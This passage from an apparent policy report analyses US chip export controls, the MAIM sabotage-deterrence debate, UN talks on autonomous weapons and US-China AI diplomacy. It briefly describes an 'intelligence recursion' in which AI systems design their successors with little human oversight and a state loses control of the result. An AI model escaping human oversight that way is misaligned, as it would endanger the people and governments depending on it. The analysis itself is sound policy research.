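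The export controls can still slow the spread of dangerous AI abilities. Because most leading Chinese models are open, a delay gives defenders longer to fix software flaws before anyone can download a model that exploits them. The controls might also give American companies time to be careful, but they don't require companies to use it that way.

### Bargaining power and costs

Washington gained little from Beijing by reopening H200 sales, because Beijing did not want its companies to buy the chips. Access to rented compute may give Washington more leverage, since Chinese companies are using it now and their suppliers need licences by February 2027. Before the November rule, Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggested that leaving cloud access open preserved leverage for later and let the US government see what Chinese companies were doing. The new rule uses some of that leverage and could push customers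 towards suppliers that Washington cannot observe. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes a choice between trading the controls away and enforcing them firmly, and predicts something in between. The argument for using the controls to bargain needs evidence that China made a concession on AI in return for chips, and neither government has announced one.

The clearest cost of the controls is lost sales. China imported almost $18 billion worth of Nvidia's H20 chips between their introduction in 2024 and their restriction in April 2025. While AI chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell to other customers instead, so the loss would be greater if demand elsewhere weakened.

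Allies bear some of the costs too. Companies have invested more than $30 billion in data centres in Malaysia and neighbouring countries, much of it to serve Chinese customers. TSMC and Samsung have paused some shipments to Chinese companies, including chips for phones, while they work out what the November rule allows.

American toolmakers complain that Dutch and Japanese companies could make sales that American rules prohibited. Partly because of those sales, Chinese companies legally bought $38 billion of equipment from five leading suppliers in 2024, 66 per cent more than in 2022 (Asia Financial's *China Bought $40bn Advanced Chip Tools Despite Curbs*). Congressional investigators want allies to adopt broader bans, under which the Dutch and Japanese companies would lose some of their largest customers.

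China can retaliate against the chip controls by withholding materials. It controls many of the raw materials critical to chipmaking, according to BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. Its restrictions on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, also threaten manufacturers outside the AI industry. These restrictions stem from the two governments' fight over tariffs as well as from the chip controls. The threat of retaliation makes it risky for Washington to tighten the controls further.

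The controls have not stopped China from negotiating. The remote-access rule took effect on the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and Trump announced their plan for "joint guardrails" the next day. The controls could still make a detailed agreement harder to reach. If a treaty capped each country's compute at its present level, China would accept a permanent disadvantage that American policy helped create, so Beijing would probably ask for access to chips in return.

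## Deterring a rival by threatening sabotage

A government that cannot stop a rival's AI project by withholding chips, and has no agreement limiting it, could threaten to disrupt the project before it succeeds. The main argument is that the first state to build far superior AI might be able to disarm or coerce all the others. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang set out the best-known version of this strategy in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). They called it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

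### What a decisive advantage would require

A decisive advantage is a lead so large that even a nuclear-armed rival could not seriously resist. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a response to critics of MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) think the most plausible route is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and design their own successors. A country only months ahead could then gain an enormous lead in ability. Its AI scientists and engineers could develop missile defences, drones and cyberweapons faster than any rival could respond. Humans would also oversee very little of a recursion, so the country might lose control of the result, which would endanger its allies too.

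To gain a decisive advantage this way, the leader would have to open a gap that rivals could not close by stealing its model, and turn its research into weapons that work in the field. It would also have to remove nearly all of its rivals' ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons before they realised what was happening.

Some analysts doubt that any state could do all this. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, written at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, Wildeford and Delaney note that AI improved at a manageable pace between 2022 and 2025, without a sudden jump, and that China stayed only about six months behind. They also think China could very probably steal an American model. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small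 steps and at different times in different fields. Many of the advantages would take years to appear, because scientists would still have to validate discoveries and factories would have to make the products.

Nuclear weapons are probably the biggest obstacle. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that advanced AI will produce neither a reliable disarming strike nor a perfect defence. He reasons that an attacker could not test such a complex operation in real conditions, and that the defender could disconnect its command systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver its weapons.

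Fearon's argument suggests that even a state with far better AI probably couldn't attack a major nuclear power safely. War is still a risk because leaders act on what they believe. Karl Mueller of RAND points out in the same collection that a government might attack a rival's project because it feared a disarming strike, even if such a strike was technically impossible.

### How the threat would work

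Suppose country A is building a system that country B fears. MAIM works only if B can see the project, judges it intolerable and can disable it, and if A believes that B would do so. A would then expect to lose the project and might choose a slower path or negotiate. The threat is mutual if A can do the same to B. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose an escalation ladder, from limited covert interference to open attack, so that a state has several chances to back down.

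Each link is weaker than its counterpart in nuclear deterrence:

| Link | Nuclear deterrence | Threatened sabotage of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the danger | Satellites and radars can detect a missile attack | Large data centres are visible, but it is hard to tell from outside what their models can do |
| Judging it intolerable | A nuclear attack is an unmistakable event | Progress comes in steps that may each look like ordinary research |
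| Being able to act | Surviving weapons can devastate the attacker | Sabotage might only delay the project |
| Being believed | The defender retaliates after suffering an attack | The saboteur strikes first, against a state that may have nuclear weapons |

Hendrycks and Khoja think that critics make too much of comparisons between Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to stop a project before it becomes dangerous. They compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. MAIM also does not require a state to identify the saboteur, since the prospect of losing a project can deter the state whoever is responsible.

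Sabotage can stop a project even if the attacker is anonymous. But the sabotaged country cannot negotiate with an unknown attacker, and it may retaliate against the wrong country. Iran is also an easier target than the United States or China because it has no nuclear weapons to respond with.

### When sabotage would look worthwhile

Country B's choice can be written as a comparison. Let p be the probability that A's project will give it a decisive advantage if B does nothing, and L the loss to B if that happens. Let C be the direct cost of sabotage, r the probability that A retaliates and R the damage from retaliation. If sabotage would certainly end the danger, B does better to act when

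pL > C + rR.

Suppose, with invented numbers in arbitrary units, that L = 1,000, C = 10, r = 0.2 and R = 500. B's expected loss from sabotage is 10 + 0.2 × 500 = 110, so B does better to act if p is above 11 per cent. If sabotage would remove only half the danger, p would have to be above 22 per cent.

Suppose B's analysts think A's project is equally likely to be close to success (p = 30 per cent) or far from it (p = 2 per cent). The average is 16 per cent, which gives an expected loss of 160, so B attacks. If B knew that the project was far from success, the expected loss would be 20 and B would leave it alone. Uncertainty therefore gives B a reason to attack a project that may pose little threat.

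Uncertainty can also stop B from attacking. If sabotage removes only half the danger, it prevents an average loss of 80 but causes B a loss of 110, so B holds back. If B had known the project was close to success, it would have attacked, because sabotage would then have prevented a loss of 150.

Real governments could not estimate these numbers with any confidence. L might be the end of national independence and R might be a nuclear war, so a small change in an estimated probability could reverse the decision. In the first example, doubling the chance of retaliation to 40 per cent would raise B's expected loss from sabotage from 110 to 210, and B would no longer attack at an average p of 16 per cent.

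### Unclear thresholds and fast progress

The most common objection is that there is no clear point at which to act. Hendrycks has suggested acting when thousands of AI systems are doing AI research with no human involvement. But companies already use AI to help build its successors, and they can hand over a little more of the work each month without ever taking a step that obviously justifies an attack. David Abecassis makes this point in *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of superintelligence. He adds that developers struggle to predict what their next model will be able to do, and that a finished model can gain abilities through later training and better software around it. A foreign intelligence agency would find it even harder to predict or track these abilities.

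Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested them by taking down the power grid. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Russia probably flies them more cautiously because it cannot be sure what would get them shot down.

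Ambiguity works better in these examples than it would for AI research. An attack on a power grid is a hostile act at any scale, so a state can avoid the danger by not attempting one. A state with an AI industry can stay clear of an ambiguous limit on AI research only by giving up some ordinary work, and its companies may not know which work to give up.

Poor visibility makes the problem worse. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than MAIM assumes. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests using the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but MIRI's essay calls this circular, because B's threat to act at a threshold isn't credible until B has the inspections it needs to monitor that threshold. Hendrycks and Khoja expect espionage to provide enough information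 at first and inspections to add to it later. Espionage might reveal a huge project, but it is less likely to show whether the project has reached a particular level of ability.

If recursive self-improvement produced superintelligence within days or weeks, as Abecassis thinks possible, a state threatening sabotage might notice too late to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections are for months to years, and that states could choose earlier thresholds for sabotage if progress turned out to be faster. Mazarr points out that a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could use it to prevent the attack, so the threat of sabotage may encourage states to rush to build superintelligence first.

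Analysts also disagree about whether a faster race would be more dangerous. Sarah Kreps, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks the main danger is a long period in which states are unsure of each other's abilities, so a faster and more transparent race could be more stable. Miles Brundage, formerly a policy researcher at OpenAI, argues in the same collection that speed itself leads companies and countries to neglect safety and security. The example above supports Kreps's view that uncertainty is dangerous, but it gives no reason to think that speed would reduce uncertainty, and competitors in a hurry may be less willing to show each other their work.

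### Protected computing and retaliation

Sabotage may also fail. Wildeford and Delaney note that a state could rebuild damaged data centres, spread training across several sites or move it underground. Mazarr summarises an earlier essay in which he and two RAND colleagues argued that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

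Tabletop exercises, in which people play the governments and companies, provide a little evidence. MIRI's essay reports that American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other covertly, which slowed both sides without stopping either. Abecassis admits that the sample is small. Players also do not face the real consequences of an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier projects are still easy to disrupt. The projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, and their data centres are so large and give off so much heat that they would be hard to put underground. Protecting them would take time and money that the developer could otherwise spend on research. This argument is a reasonable case for expecting delays in the near term. It does not show that a determined state would give up, and it would weaken if developers learned to train frontier models across many smaller sites.

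If sabotage only delays a project, A may have little reason to stop. Critics at RAND observe that halting a programme would leave A about as badly off as losing it to an attack, so A might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat could still steer A away from the riskiest methods, such as an intelligence recursion, and that if A went ahead and protected its project, its rivals would at least know its intentions. They do not think a state would pursue dominance whatever the consequences if it expected such a strong response.

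B could make up for weak sabotage by threatening broader punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI. But this would bring B closer to ordinary war, in which A would be more likely to retaliate. According to Wildeford and Delaney, the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review said the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They think China might prefer risking American domination to risking nuclear war, and that American leaders might dismiss a Chinese threat as a bluff.

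Today, most people regard training an AI model as legitimate and a missile strike on a data centre as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as governments understand the stakes, and say states could treat a bid for total dominance as an act of war. Escalating one step at a time could also show that B was serious, but each step gives A a chance to retaliate and increases the chance that the two sides misread each other's intentions.

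### Incentives to strike early

Critics at RAND warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other for a critical moment that neither can recognise. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race to superintelligence creates this danger whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. Russia, for instance, has little chance of catching up and might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that agreed thresholds and gradual escalation would make such a war less likely.

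Their reply is persuasive about the source of the fear, but less so as a defence of an explicit doctrine. Publicly threatening sabotage gives rivals a reason to protect and hide their projects, which can make an early strike more attractive.

Suppose, with the invented numbers, that B could wait a year and learn whether A's project was close to success. If sabotage would still work then, the expected loss from waiting is 65, the average of 110 if the project is close and B sabotages it and 20 if it is distant and B leaves it alone. Attacking now means a loss of 110, so B waits. But if A is moving the project to a protected site, where sabotage would remove only half the danger, the loss for a close project rises to 260 (110 from the sabotage and 150 from the remaining danger). The expected loss from waiting is then 140, so B does better to attack at once.

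The leading country also has a reason to attack. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) analysed three scenarios and judged preventive war unlikely overall, but more likely to be fought to preserve a monopoly on artificial general intelligence than to prevent one. MAIM is mostly about a laggard restraining the leader, so it may not address the more likely danger, an attack by the leader.

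### Whether governments think this way

*Superintelligence Strategy* presents MAIM both as a prediction of how states will behave and as advice on how they should. Delaney tests the prediction by dividing it into three claims, with China as the state that threatens sabotage. He estimates a 70 per cent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China does expect this, he estimates a 60 per cent chance that it will act and delay American development by at least six months. If it does, he estimates a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying the three estimates gives a chance of about 25 per cent that all three claims hold.

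These are one researcher's guesses, but they show how a strategy with several plausible steps can still be unlikely to work. Even if each step had an 80 per cent chance of succeeding, the strategy would have only about a 51 per cent chance.

Mazarr saw little sign in early 2026 that either government was thinking this way. American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay ahead, while Chinese experts mostly expected a gradual competition in which using AI widely mattered as much as having the best model. The channel for AI incidents that Trump and Xi agreed to set up in September 2026 is a step towards reassurance and involves no threat of sabotage.

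### What would make the rivalry more stable

The two sides of this debate disagree most sharply about whether AI projects should remain vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja want rival projects to stay visible and open to disruption, so that nobody can make a secret bid for dominance. Mazarr thinks this gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards, because peace held when neither side could expect to get away with a first strike. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while improving intelligence, keeping up in AI and making their data centres and wider societies more resilient. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour resilience and ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons.

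If progress is gradual, resilience is the better choice, because no single project would be worth a war. But if AI doing research alone could produce a sudden leap, well-protected projects might force rivals to choose between striking early and accepting defeat. The gap between American and Chinese models has so far been small and fairly steady, which favours resilience, but this is weak evidence of what would happen once AI could do research alone.

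Clear thresholds would help in either case, and they would be easier to monitor if they concerned physical things. MIRI's essay suggests advanced chip production or the concentration of compute in large data centres, both of which come well before a dangerous model. However, such limits would also delay useful AI.

Letting rivals see into AI facilities could prevent attacks based on exaggerated fears. In the example, reliable proof that A's project was far from success would protect it from sabotage. But visibility has to be selective. Delaney notes that supporters of MAIM might want companies to forgo the strongest cybersecurity so that rivals could see what they were doing, but this would also make models easier to steal. Agreed inspections could provide some of the same reassurance without exposing the weights. Delaney also suggests building data centres far from cities and military bases,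 so that an attack would kill fewer people and look less like the start of a war.

Governments would also need communication channels that work during a cyberattack. If B's interference with a data centre also cut A's links to its leaders or nuclear forces, A could mistake limited sabotage for the start of a disarming strike. A protected line, separate from the networks each side might target, would let B state its demands and A explain its project's purpose. Neither would have to believe the other without evidence, so Delaney recommends research into verification to both supporters and opponents of MAIM.

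## Negotiations on autonomous weapons and military AI

A treaty can spell out what each government may do, whereas threats of sabotage leave each guessing what its rival will tolerate. The military AI treaty that governments have worked on longest would cover autonomous weapons, which they have discussed since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). On 21 November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years developing an "instrument", a term that covers both a binding treaty and a non-binding declaration.

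### How the convention makes rules

Most of the CCW's rules are in protocols on particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. To prepare a new protocol, the parties usually ask a group of governmental experts, mainly diplomats, lawyers and military officers, to draft text. The parties then decide whether to negotiate a protocol, and later whether to adopt it. A finished protocol binds only the governments that choose to join it.

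Until that last step, the consensus rule lets any state block a protocol, even one it would be free not to join. A state may want to do so because a protocol with many members could turn opinion against a weapon, discourage its suppliers and make allies reluctant to fight alongside an army that uses it.

The threat of a veto also weakens texts, since the other parties may prefer weak rules to none. The convention has produced no new law restricting a weapon in 30 years, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of reporting by The Guardian. (A 2003 protocol deals with clearing explosives left after a war.) Many governments still prefer this forum. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Japan and South Korea both stressed the importance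 of the major powers taking part.

### Prohibiting some weapons and regulating others

Most supporters of a treaty want it to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. According to Anews, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law, would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and would restrict the others. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023) describes possible restrictions from an earlier round of talks, including limits on the types of target and on how long and over how wide an area a weapon may operate.

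Limits on time and area matter because a commander's information goes out of date. An officer who has just watched a kilometre of road through a drone's camera can judge who will be there over the next ten minutes, but nobody can judge who will be in a whole district over the next day.

The proposal would treat some weapons differently from the non-binding text that the expert group adopted in September 2026:

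| Example | ICRC's proposal | September 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles | Allow, with limits | Allow, with "control and human judgment" |
| A drone that searches an area for tanks | Allow, with limits | Allow, with "control and human judgment" |
| A drone that searches for armed people | Prohibit | No special rule |
| A weapon whose effects its users cannot foresee | Prohibit | No express ban, but users must be able to understand its expected effects |

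The right-hand column is based on how Brazil and the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, described the text at the preparatory meeting. The text restricts weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, but using such a weapon is already illegal. A ban on targeting people would add much more to existing law.

The argument for that ban starts from the fact that a person's status can change in seconds, whereas a tank is normally a military target. A soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight is no longer a lawful target, and software that recognises rifles may not be able to tell a soldier from a farmer guarding his animals. The UN human rights office also warned that weapons that target people could become available to armed groups and criminals, Anews reported.

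An army facing an infantry assault could want autonomous weapons that target people for the same reasons it wants machine guns. The proposed line also depends on what the software looks for rather than who dies, since a weapon that targets tanks also kills their crews. Better sensors might eventually resolve the objection about mistakes, but people who think a machine should never select a human being to kill would still object.

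### What counts as autonomy and control

*CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks, describes a dispute in September 2025 over the word "identify". The chair's draft covered weapons that can "select and engage" a target without human intervention. By December, the expert group's working draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), covered weapons that can "identify, select, and engage" a target. The added word narrows the definition if a weapon has to perform all three functions by itself, in which case a drone that searches for targets people have already identified might not be covered.

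In a UN-transcribed session on 4 September 2026, the chair explained how to read the final definition. It applies to a weapon based on what the weapon can do, whatever its designers mainly intended. A drone with an autonomous mode therefore counts even if its maker expected people to fly it. But the definition leaves out attacks on a specific group of targets that military personnel have chosen. It would cover a drone sent to destroy any tank in a valley, but not one sent to destroy three particular tanks.

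On this reading, the terminal guidance that both sides use in Ukraine probably falls outside the definition, because the operator picks the target. Targeting software such as Lavender probably does too, as long as a person formally approves each attack. A treaty based on this definition would not cover some of the most disputed military uses of AI.

Governments also disagree about what human control means. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the United States objected in an earlier round to the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". It said that humanitarian law contains no such requirement and that states interpret the terms differently. It wanted the group to describe existing legal duties in detail, along with measures that help armies fulfil them.

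Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged negotiators to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". At the September meeting, the chair and several delegations instead quoted the agreed phrase as "control and human judgment". With that wording, a government could argue that limits programmed into the software count as control. Italy said that people can exercise control and judgment directly or indirectly, and Türkiye said for the record that the phrase does not require constant direct control.

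The phrase could therefore cover both an officer who approves each strike and one who programs a search area hours earlier. The United States objects that states understand the words differently, which is correct but is also a good reason for a treaty to define them.

### The September text

The expert group had met for 30 days over three years when it adopted its report. Russia and the United States had insisted on changes to widely supported provisions, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The final version has no references to:

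- the design and development of weapons
- international law other than humanitarian law
- ethical considerations
- predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

Some of these cuts have practical consequences. Engineers determine much of a weapon's behaviour long before a commander uses it, so rules that apply only once it is on the battlefield may come too late. Human rights law governs police and border guards in peacetime, when humanitarian law mostly does not apply. Investigators would need traceability, the ability to reconstruct why a weapon attacked, to hold anyone responsible.

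Washington sought flexibility on human judgment in particular, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. Austria complained at the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, but it still considered the text a solid basis for a treaty, as did Brazil and Mexico. The weaker text still has some value because Russia, China and the United States had never before accepted a common description of these weapons.

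### The Review Conference of November 2026

Support for a treaty grew quickly before the conference. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate. A year later Human Rights Watch counted 76, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties. That is a majority, but the convention does not take votes. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) formally proposed negotiations. Human Rights Watch (2026) and two other campaign groups wanted the negotiations to finish within a year.

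The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Diplomats told reporters that Russian objections to the rules of procedure led to the cancellation of some formal sessions, according to the Greek outlet Infocom. Diplomats quoted in The Guardian accused Russia of deliberate obstruction, but said the Americans had looked for a way to reach consensus. The parties also shut non-members out of some talks. Egypt's delegation, one of those excluded, shouted at the conference president on the last day.

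Much of the final night's argument was about wording. The conference president, Julien Thoeni of Switzerland, explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that the parties chose a weaker verb because some delegations would not accept "negotiate". Under the mandate, states are to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument during 2027 and 2028. The expert group is due to recommend in 2028 whether the instrument should be legally binding.

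The outcome is a small step forward. Under the previous mandate, recorded in United Nations (2025), the experts had to produce only "a set of elements of an instrument". They must now develop the instrument itself. But they work by consensus, so Russia or any other party can block a recommendation for a binding protocol in 2028. The parties would need consensus again to adopt one. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that the possibility of a binding agreement "is still open", as it was before the conference.

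### Why governments want different results

Russia considers existing law sufficient and told the September meeting that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. It wants the expert group to remain a place for discussion. Russia also has an obvious military reason to avoid new restrictions, since it is fighting a war in which jamming gives autonomous weapons an advantage.

The United States prefers national guidelines to a binding treaty. It told the same meeting that experts still needed to work out how humanitarian law applies and when states should review a modified weapon. It proposed a multi-year mandate, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. These proposals would make a future text more precise, but they would leave the American armed forces free to develop autonomous weapons in the meantime.

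Israel joined the United States and Russia in opposing the treaty proposal, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. In earlier rounds, Israel argued that existing humanitarian law was sufficient and that autonomous weapons could make attacks more precise.

India asked for more time to deliberate. It does not want rules to stigmatise new technology or impede legitimate research, and it said that states "inhabit different security realities". India has territorial disputes with two nuclear-armed neighbours, China and Pakistan, so accepting limits that a neighbour then ignored would be riskier for India than for most states.

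China's position is less clear. The Guardian's report listed it among the states willing to support or accept a protocol, but in September China asked only for a "mutually acceptable mandate" reached by consensus. China defines the weapons it would ban so narrowly that it could support a protocol in general and still oppose one that restricted its own programmes. Russia was blocking the talks, so China did not have to reveal what kind of protocol it would sign.

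Ukraine supported or was willing to accept a protocol, according to the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua. Ukraine depends on drones, but a protocol based on the September definition would probably still allow terminal guidance. Most of Ukraine's European backers are also more open to new rules than Russia is.

American allies are also divided. The Guardian listed France, Germany, the UK, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye among the opponents of a new binding law. Türkiye said that the experts' work should never become the basis for a binding treaty, but France was less clearly opposed. It had said in September that it could accept a mandate to negotiate, although it was ready to settle for less.

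Austria, a leading supporter of a treaty, wants legal clarity instead of many national interpretations that could undermine humanitarian law. The Philippines argued that the matter concerns every country, not only the military powers. Many supporters have no large autonomous weapons programme, so they would give up little under a treaty that would restrain stronger states.

Singapore replied that a binding treaty would hardly be effective if the states with the most advanced weapons stayed out. This is the main objection to proceeding without those states, and it applies to every other forum.

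### The General Assembly, declarations and summits

The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote, so no single state can veto its resolutions. In October 2026, 163 states in its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The resolution is not binding, and a government can vote for it without offering to give up any weapons. Only about 100 states supported a treaty in Geneva the following month, although fewer attended.

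The UN General Assembly could start formal negotiations or adopt a treaty by majority vote, as it did with the Arms Trade Treaty. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked that treaty at a conference that required consensus, so its supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it days later. China abstained but joined in 2020, while the United States signed and later renounced its signature. A majority can therefore create a treaty that a major power eventually joins, but it cannot prevent a major power from withdrawing its support.

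South Africa, which wants a treaty, warned in September that moving the talks elsewhere could deepen divisions. Panama raised another option, Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of parties call a conference on a new protocol. This would get around a veto on starting negotiations, but it might not prevent a veto on adopting the protocol, because the conference must adopt it in the same way as the original convention, which governments adopted by consensus.

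The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy as an alternative in February 2023. Governments that endorse it promise to review weapons for legality, train operators, test systems and maintain the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. It covers all military AI, including the decision-support systems that the CCW talks leave out. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. It is voluntary and has no way to check compliance.

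The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on responsible military AI in the same month. The United States endorsed the 2024 pledge from Seoul, but China declined to sign it. At the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the non-binding declaration, and both the United States and China declined.

These voluntary promises can still help armies that want to be careful, for example by giving them a common standard for testing. But they offer little assurance to a government that fears its rival is cheating, because that government would need evidence of what the rival's weapons actually do.

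### What inspectors could check

Inspecting a drone's hardware reveals little about its autonomy, because the software determines whether a person has to choose the target. A state could show inspectors a drone that waits for human approval, then remove that requirement from the whole fleet with a software update after they leave.

Reading the code would help only if inspectors could also confirm that drones in the field were running it. Even then, they would struggle to predict how an image-recognition model would behave in unfamiliar conditions. Few governments would allow such access anyway. Türkiye insisted that nothing in the September report should require states to share source code or training data.

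Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions already requires its parties to review the legality of new weapons (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). The United States, India, Israel and Türkiye are not parties, and states that carry out reviews rarely publish them. It is also unclear when an update changes a weapon enough to need another review, a question that France and the United States both listed among those the experts had not settled.

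Some physical features are easier to verify. A drone without a radio receiver cannot take an order to abort after launch. Its battery or fuel limits how long it can search, and its warhead limits the damage. An agreement could require a receiver and limit the other features, and a software update could not change them. But the presence of a receiver would not prove that anyone was using it, and jamming could cut the link.

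The number of operators an army has can provide a rough check on its claim that a human approved each attack. Suppose the army launches 1,000 drones that all attack within an hour, and a proper review takes an operator one minute. The reviews would take almost 17 hours in total, so the army would need at least 17 operators working without a break. Five operators could properly review at most 300 of the attacks in that hour.

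Records could provide evidence about particular attacks. A weapon could store the image of its target, the search area and the time an operator approved the strike. The army would compute a short digital fingerprint of each record and send only the fingerprint to an outside body the same day. If a disputed strike killed civilians, the army could release the full record, and investigators could recompute its fingerprint and compare it with the one sent earlier. The two would not match if someone had altered the record in between.

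This method protects most military secrets, but it cannot show that the original record was true, and an army might never file a record for an unlawful strike. Investigators could look for missing records by comparing those on file with wreckage and witness accounts. A treaty would also have to require such records, and the September text no longer mentions traceability.

### A treaty without the major powers

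Supporters of a separate treaty often cite the ban on anti-personnel mines. The previous CCW Review Conference in 2021 also ended without an agreement to negotiate, and campaigners suggested that willing states go ahead and put pressure on the others. That approach had largely worked for mines, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*.

Canada led the effort to ban anti-personnel mines after the CCW agreed only to restrict them in 1996. Governments concluded a ban outside the CCW the next year, and about 160 states now belong to the treaty. Its members have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines. The United States never joined, but for decades it hardly used such mines. In 2008, another group of states banned cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area.

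The United States, Russia and China belong to neither treaty, and the war in Ukraine has put both under strain. Russia has used mines and cluster munitions on a large scale. Ukraine, which does not belong to the cluster-munition treaty, has also used cluster munitions, and received them from the United States in 2023. The United States sent Ukraine anti-personnel mines the following year, even though Ukraine belonged to the mine-ban treaty.

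Lithuania left the cluster-munition convention in March 2025. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland then left the mine ban between December 2025 and February 2026. All five border Russia, and their governments concluded that they could no longer renounce a weapon their most likely enemy was using. This is an example of the security dilemma, and it would be expected if Singapore's objection is right. Most members far from Russia have not withdrawn.

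Autonomous weapons would be harder to ban this way. By the 1990s many generals thought mines had limited military value, whereas armies now expect autonomy to be decisive when jamming cuts radio links. Mines and unexploded bomblets are also easy to recognise, and photographs of the children they maimed helped campaigners. The wreckage of an autonomous drone may look just like that of a piloted one, so it would be harder to shame a government for using autonomous weapons.

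A treaty among willing states could restrict its members' exports, deny armed groups some sources of supply and stop police forces from buying weapons that target people. It would probably have less effect on a war between major powers. Governments might be less likely to withdraw if the treaty focused on banning weapons that target people and allowed the defensive weapons they rely on most, such as guns that shoot down missiles. Estonia or Poland might accept that limit in peacetime, but their reasons to abandon it would be strongest if Russia started using the banned weapons near their borders.

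## Talks between Washington and Beijing, and proposed treaties

The United States and China can settle some questions about AI between themselves, though a ban on some autonomous weapons would need the consent of many governments. Since 2024 the two countries have agreed to hold talks, to warn each other of dangerous AI incidents and, according to American officials, to keep people involved in military decisions. These agreements don't limit how powerful a model may be, but researchers have drafted treaties that would do so by capping the compute anyone may use to train one.

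### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024 but issued no joint statement. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese objected to American restrictions on technology. Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at President Biden's National Security Council, later said that the American experts had focused on safety and the Chinese on export controls, according to Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Signal AI Safety Protocol Talks* (2026).

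Apart from the Lima statement on nuclear weapons that November, little followed for two years. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, Xi named AI, telecom fraud and infectious diseases among the subjects on which the two countries could work together. It was unclear how the White House responded, according to The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in ‘Truly Great Meeting’* (2025).

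Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 restarted the talks. On the flight home, he said that he and Xi had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails". Asked which ones, he replied, "the guardrails that we talk about all the time". China's foreign ministry said the leaders had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, TAG24 reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol", mainly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists and criminals.

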